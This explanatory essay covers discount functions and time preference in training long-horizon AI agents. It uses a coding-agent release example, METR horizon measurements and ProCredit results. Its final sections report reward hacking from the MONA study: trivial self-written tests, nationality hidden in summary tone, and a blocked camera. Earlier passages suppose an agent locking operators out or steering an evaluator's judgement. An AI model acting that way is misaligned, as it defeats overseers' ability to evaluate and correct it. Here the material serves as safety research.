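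People trained to add up a clip's rewards equally will give answers that fit γ = 1, so their answers don't reveal how patient they are. This training may be a good way to get a clean estimate of the reward, but the developer then has to find the discount function from other evidence. In the training experiment, the learned rewards also performed comparatively poorly, even though people followed the partial-return model as intended. The researchers attribute this to that model's identifiability problems.

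Asking both questions about the same clips could be more useful. In a deterministic task, judgements by regret and by partial return differ only in the values of the clip's starting and ending states. If two clips start in the same state, the gap between an evaluator's two answers reflects what she expects to happen after the clips end. A developer could tell her what will happen, vary only the date, and measure how the gap shrinks as the date gets later. But rewording the question has such small effects that this would take a great many answers.

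Developers can also wait to ask for a rating until the evaluator has seen the consequences. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2025, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately is rating her forecast of how it will turn out, and that an AI system can raise the rating by making that forecast more optimistic. They therefore showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In tests with shopping, restaurant and course advice, assistants trained this way served users better than assistants trained on ordinary feedback.

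Although users can judge a result better in hindsight, their ratings are then probably weaker evidence of how they value delay. A user who rates a thorough repair after waiting a week for it may largely neglect the length of the wait, as people in the cold-water experiments did with the length of an episode. A developer who relied on these ratings alone could conclude that nobody minds waiting. Developers would do better to ask users afterwards how good the result was, and to measure how they value delay while the wait is still ahead of them.

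### Comparisons that would measure a discount function

Suppose a company offers a coding agent with two levels of service. In a premium week, the agent finishes the user's requests in half the usual time, so she gets the benefit that same week. She can have premium service for part of the next 16 weeks, and has to choose between the first *a* weeks and all the remaining ones. If g is what a premium week adds for her, and d(t) is her weight on a week that starts t weeks from now, she is indifferent when

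$$g\,[d(0) + \dots + d(a-1)] = g\,[d(a) + \dots + d(15)].$$

The gain g cancels, so the developer doesn't need to know her utility function. In 2016, Arthur Attema and colleagues published a method based on this idea. It avoids the problem with Ana and Ben, whose choices between single rewards were consistent with many discount rates.

Someone who doesn't discount is indifferent when the 16 weeks are split at week eight. An impatient user gives up a longer stretch later for a shorter one now, so her point of indifference comes earlier. The developer can find it to within a week by halving the range four times. He first asks her to choose between the first eight weeks and the last eight. If she prefers the first eight, he then asks her to choose between the first four and the last twelve, and so on.

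One split measures how impatient she is overall but not the shape of her discount function. To find the shape, the developer asks the same questions about 16-week windows that start later. The table shows where three users would split each window. All three split the first one at five weeks, and the middle row is based on the assumption that "the present" lasts one week.

| Discount function | Window starts now | Next week | In 16 weeks |
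|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 per week | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.75, δ = 0.911 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.24 per week | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.8 |

For the window that starts in 16 weeks, the hyperbolic user's split differs from the other two users' splits by at least a week and a half. The quasi-hyperbolic and exponential users differ by about two days, so to tell them apart, the developer would have to let users split the window by days and average over many users.

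Several things other than time preference could change the split. A user with a deadline in week three wants premium service that week however patient she is, so the developer should start different users on different dates and ask each one when she expects to be busy. She may also doubt that she will receive the later premium weeks, and if so, a written guarantee should change her answer. The developer can check separability by adding the same premium week to both options, just after the window. If the split changes, the value of a premium week depends on the weeks around it, and the equation above doesn't hold. A version without delay, like the shrinking payments in the previous section, would show how much of the pattern comes from faulty arithmetic.

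The choices should also have consequences, so at the end of the session the company picks one of the user's answers at random and gives her the service she chose. Repeating some questions within the session shows how much her answers vary by chance.

After 16 weeks, when the later window is about to begin, the developer asks about it again, with the same chance that the new answers will count. The user has then answered the same three questions that Priya faced about her days off. Suppose a user split the first window at five weeks and, on the same day, the later window at seven. If she now splits the later window at five, she is more impatient about the present at both dates, as a hyperbolic discounter would be. If she keeps to seven, she has followed her plan. Her first answer may have reflected an unusually busy spring, and a hyperbola fitted to that day's answers would have wrongly predicted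 that she would change her mind.

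## What each assumption makes a long-horizon agent do

Suppose a coding agent can release a program at step 100 for a reward of 10, or run ten more steps of tests and release it at step 110 for 15. Nothing else earns a reward. Every agent below assigns these same rewards until the evaluator herself changes, so the agents behave differently only because they make different assumptions about time.

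### The release decision

An agent with exponential discounting compares 10 with 15γ^10 whatever the date, because any further delay reduces the value of both releases by the same factor. It waits if γ^10 exceeds 2/3, so γ must exceed about 0.960. If the agent splits the same tests into twenty shorter steps, γ must exceed about 0.980. An agent with γ = 0.97 therefore runs the tests if they take ten steps but skips them if they take twenty. At γ = 1, the agent waits for any improvement, even from 10 to 10.01, for as long as the task allows.

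| Weights | At step 0: early release | At step 0: late release | At step 100: early release | At step 100: late release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 3.66 | 4.97 | 10 | 13.57 |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 10 | 8.98 |
| 1/(1+0.1t) | 0.91 | 1.25 | 10 | 7.5 |
| β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 2.20 | 2.98 | 10 | 8.14 |

The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents both reverse their preference, but at different times. The hyperbolic agent values the two releases equally at step 90 and prefers the early one after that. The quasi-hyperbolic agent still prefers to wait at step 99 and switches only when it can release immediately. A developer who inspected both agents' plans at step 95 would find the problem only in the hyperbolic agent.

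These weights are much steeper than the ones measured in people. The hyperbolic agent reverses only if k is above 0.05 per step. The curve fitted to Thaler's steepest answer has a k of 4 per year, so a step would have to last more than four and a half days. The β-δ agent reverses only if β is below two thirds, assuming no other discounting. The average estimate for rewards other than money was 0.75. With that β, the agent would still wait for a late release worth 15, but not for one worth 13. In a task that lasts an afternoon, present bias could plausibly cause a reversal, but the hyperbolic curve could not.

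A pool of evaluators can also reverse its preference here, even if each evaluator is consistent. If half the evaluators use a discount factor of 0.99 and half use 0.9, their average valuation favours the late release at the start, by 2.48 to 1.83, and the early one at step 100, by 10 to 9.40.

### Paying to remove the early option

With the hyperbolic weights, a resolute agent keeps its plan and releases at step 110. A naïve agent plans to wait but releases at step 100. A sophisticated agent foresees this and, unless it can bind itself, also releases at step 100. The naïve and sophisticated agents differ in what they do beforehand. As with the gym membership, the naïve agent might pay at the start for a test server it never uses.

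They also differ when the agent can give up its permission to release early. At the start, the late release is worth 1.25 and the early one 0.91, so the sophisticated agent would sacrifice up to about 0.34 in value to remove the early option.

| Agent | What it does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Releases at step 110 | 1.25 |
| Naïve | Plans to wait, releases at step 100 | 0.91 |
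| Sophisticated, unable to commit | Releases at step 100 | 0.91 |
| Sophisticated, pays 0.2 to commit | Releases at step 110 | 1.05 |

The naïve agent would not give up anything, because it expects to wait anyway. The most the sophisticated agent would give up rises to about 0.5 near step 66, then falls to zero at step 90. At step 100 it would give up as much as 2.5 to get the option back.

Such a commitment helps an evaluator who wants the tests beforehand, is glad afterwards that they were run, and wavers only when the program is ready to ship. But if she has learned something in the meantime, it prevents her from acting on it. Suppose there is a one in five chance that, by step 100, somebody finds a security flaw in the version now in use, which would make an early release worth 30. With no commitment, the expected value at the start is (0.8·10 + 0.2·30)/11 ≈ 1.27, slightly more than the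 1.25 from an irrevocable commitment. A commitment that lifts only if somebody reports a flaw is worth about 1.55, because it keeps the tests unless an urgent release is needed.

Evaluators can't list every good reason for an early release in advance, so a notice period is a simpler safeguard. Suppose the evaluator must request an early release before step 90. Impatience can't be her reason for asking, because under hyperbolic discounting she still prefers to wait at that stage. A request therefore suggests that something else has changed. The drawback is that nobody can respond to a flaw found at step 95 unless the developer adds an exception for emergencies.

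It also matters whose options the agent removes. An agent that gives up its own permission to release the program leaves its operators free to release it themselves. If it deletes the early build or locks them out, it settles a disagreement between the evaluator's earlier and later judgements without asking her. Developers should forbid such actions even when the agent correctly predicts that she will be tempted. A resolute agent needs the same check, because it follows the original plan without first having to commit itself.

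### A missed deadline and a change of standards

Now suppose the evaluator discounts at γ = 0.99, which makes waiting worth 13.57 to her, and the value she puts on an early release depends on whether the agent has met its earlier deadlines. If it has met them, she values an early release at 10 and wants the agent to wait. If it has missed one, she has customers to placate, so she values an early release at 16 and prefers it to waiting. She would have agreed to both judgements at the start, so her preferences are time consistent.

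A reward model that takes only the current step as input must assign the early release a single reward. If half of its training examples follow a missed deadline, that reward might settle around 13. The agent then always waits, which disappoints the evaluator whenever it is already late. Changing γ to fix those cases would make the agent choose wrongly in the others. Including whether the agent has missed a deadline in the model's input fixes both.

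A transcript's history can distort an evaluator's judgement as well as inform it. An evaluator who rates finished transcripts by their best moment and how they end would give the tested release 15 and the untested one 10, whether testing took ten steps or a thousand. Training on her ratings would not reward an agent for testing efficiently, although she might have objected strongly to the wait during it.

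In a third version, her standards change. By step 100 she cares more about speed than reliability, and values the early release at 12 and the late one at 9. If the developer fits the reward model at the start and then freezes it, the agent waits, and she gets the release she now values at 9. If the developer refits the model at step 100, the agent releases at once. By her original standards, refitting lowers the plan's value at the start from 4.97 to 3.66. As in Bob's case, either choice of standards can give the agent a reason to interfere, by not asking her again or by talking her out of the change.

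The impatient evaluator, the one with the missed deadline and the one with new standards could all produce identical logs of a plan to wait followed by a request to release. Locking in the plan to wait would help the impatient evaluator but harm the other two, so developers need to record the reason for a request as well as its timing.

### How far a constant rate reaches

The agents with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 both wait for the tests, but they treat distant consequences very differently.

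| Weights | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1/(1+0.1t) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Suppose an agent can gain 1 point now by skipping a backup, but will lose 10,000 points at step 1,000 as a result. At γ = 0.99, the discounted loss is only 0.43 points, so the agent skips the backup. At γ = 0.999, it is about 3,700 points, so the agent makes the backup. These values of γ give effective horizons of 100 and 1,000 steps, respectively. The weight on a consequence falls to roughly 0.37 at the effective horizon and soon becomes negligible beyond it. Giving a consequence 1,000 steps away at least half its original weight requires a γ of about 0.9993 or higher.

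The hyperbolic agent would make the backup because it counts the loss as 99. Its weights fall faster at first, but from about step 360 onwards they exceed those of exponential discounting with γ = 0.99. An agent that discounts the near future too steeply to finish its tests can still protect against distant losses better than one that always finishes them.

Strong discounting can also make an agent neglect the whole project. At γ = 0.95, neither release is worth more than 0.06 at the start, so any distraction with an immediate reward of 0.1 looks better.

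Raising γ can change an agent's decision and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one of two branches earns 0, then 50, then −50. Its value is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The agent takes that branch only at intermediate values of γ. A software release that wins praise and then has to be recalled has the same structure. An agent with a very short horizon gives the praise little weight, and one with a long horizon gives the recall nearly as much weight as the praise, so only an agent with a horizon in between releases the software. Testing an agent only at a low and a high γ could therefore miss the value at which it behaves worst.

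### How long agents now work

Current agents can do tasks long enough for these differences to matter, although the usual measurements don't count steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert would take to do a task that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. Agents typically work several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions.

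Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the horizon for software tasks had grown from about five hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the newer model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the test's tasks.

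*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

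Converting these hours into a discount factor requires knowing how many steps the agent takes and how long each one lasts. The test tasks in *ProCredit*, which involve operating everyday apps, took trained agents between 16 and 34 turns on average, depending on the model and the difficulty. *GEM* includes tasks of more than 100 turns. Discounting at γ = 0.95 leaves the first turn of a 100-turn success with less than 1% of the final reward.

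### How developers discount current agents

The usual practice of giving one reward at the end, without discounting (γ = 1), extends to agents on long tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) confirms this for training on automatically checked results. If each token counts as a step, discounting at 0.99 per step would leave the start of a 1,000-token answer with about 0.00004 of the final reward.

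An agent trained this way waits for the tests only if the final score distinguishes 15 from 10. If the check only establishes that the program runs, both releases earn the same reward and the agent gains nothing by testing. End-only rewards also need a result that somebody can check. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, for example in choosing a research direction. In such work, developers are more likely to need judgements of intermediate steps, and then they must again decide how to add them up.

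Scoring every step doesn't by itself make an agent impatient. *ProCredit* reruns a task's acceptance tests after each turn and rewards the agent for any increase in the share of tests passed. Without discounting (γ = 1), these rewards add up to the final share, regardless of when the agent made progress.

Developers who don't discount often make agents impatient by limiting the number of turns. According to *GEM*, treating a whole interaction as one action removes the incentive to finish quickly, so earlier projects adjusted the maximum number of turns until their agents worked efficiently. *ProCredit* used a limit of 50 turns for the app tasks. A limit gives weight 1 to everything before it and 0 to everything after. The coding agent tests its program before release when the limit is 110 turns, but has to release it untested when the limit is 105.

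A fixed limit at least keeps the agent time consistent, because it stays on the same date, but a planning window that moves with the agent does not. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which looked two steps ahead, had this problem. If the window is 105 steps, the coding agent at first sees only the early release and plans for it. At step 5 the late release enters the window, and the agent switches to waiting. An evaluator might not notice this reversal because the new plan is more patient, but it could still waste the agent's first five steps of work.

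The results of *ProCredit* by task difficulty show what developers pay when they use discounting to save time. These are the figures for the 9-billion-parameter model:

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 95.2% | 14.0 | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 78.7% | 18.0 | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 19.4% | 24.1 | 9.8% |

On hard tasks, the agent saved seven turns but succeeded half as often. The training method compares several attempts at the same task. When all the attempts succeeded, discounting gave the shortest one the highest average credit in more than 90% of cases, compared with 5% to 16% without discounting. An evaluator might well want the shortest of several successful attempts, but the agent also cut turns it needed.

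*ProCredit* also tested discounting only when every attempt had succeeded, which is close to rewarding speed only once the model is reliable. The 9-billion-parameter model's overall success rate was 74%, compared with 68% with full discounting and 78% with none. The smallest model's success rate did not fall, but the model barely became faster.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in models that reason before answering. In tests with a small model on school mathematics problems, lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could make them less accurate. For the main comparisons, the researchers considered only discounted settings that were at least as accurate in training as the undiscounted one, and picked the setting with the shortest answers. This rule assumes that evaluators never accept a loss of accuracy for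 speed and prefer the shorter answer only when accuracy is equal. Someone waiting for a rough estimate might accept a less accurate answer to get it sooner. Still, the rule makes the developer's trade-off between accuracy and length explicit, which is hard to infer from a value such as γ = 0.95 alone.

### Training agents to look one step ahead

Some researchers have proposed deliberately shortening the horizon to guard against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. An agent that plans over many steps can use an early step to undermine how people evaluate later ones. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is designed to remove the incentive to do so. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, which is equivalent to γ = 0, and an overseer adds a reward for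 how useful the step seems likely to be later.

Without the overseer, the coding agent would release at step 100, since releasing earns 10 and another test earns nothing. If the overseer gives the next test an approval of 12, the agent tests. She reaches 12 by forecasting the value of the tested release and discounting it for the wait. Under MONA, then, the system's patience depends on the overseer instead of the engineer's γ, and the system as a whole need not be short-sighted. If the overseer discounts hyperbolically, she approves of waiting at the start, but at step 100 she gives the next test only about 7.5, and the agent releases.

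Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let rewards from later steps influence the training of earlier steps.

- *Writing tests, then code.* A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on thorough tests it had not seen.
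- *Loan decisions.* A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for some applicants. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without that information.
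- *Boxes and a camera.* A simulated agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera sees the box and ends the task. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for twice the reward. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in one.

In the box experiment, longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, at some horizons it performed well without cheating. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a compromise that counts rewards fully for the next M steps and ignores later ones. A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, so a large enough distant reward could still make cheating worthwhile.

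The language-model experiments show that the mechanism works, but each had only two steps. In the coding experiment the researchers also told the model to program badly, so that training would have something to improve. The results are therefore little evidence of how much performance an agent that works for hours would lose under MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with their method gets less measured reward, almost by definition, and can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Their example is Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer would probably have given it little approval. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that contains the expected test answers. In January 2025 they advised against using it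 on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, but they expected it to become more useful as reward hacking got harder to detect and correct.

The overseer's approval also must not depend on what happens after the step. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality, because doing so improved the copy's decisions and therefore the agent's approval.

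This conflicts with the advice to ask evaluators for ratings after they have seen the consequences. Hindsight ratings better measure whether the tested release was worth 15, but training on them also rewards an agent for making the consequences look good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight for very capable systems. Developers could use hindsight ratings to check and improve the overseer's forecasts without rewarding the agent for the outcomes she sees. She might then approve the next ten steps of tests because earlier tests had caught serious faults, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding the faults it found.
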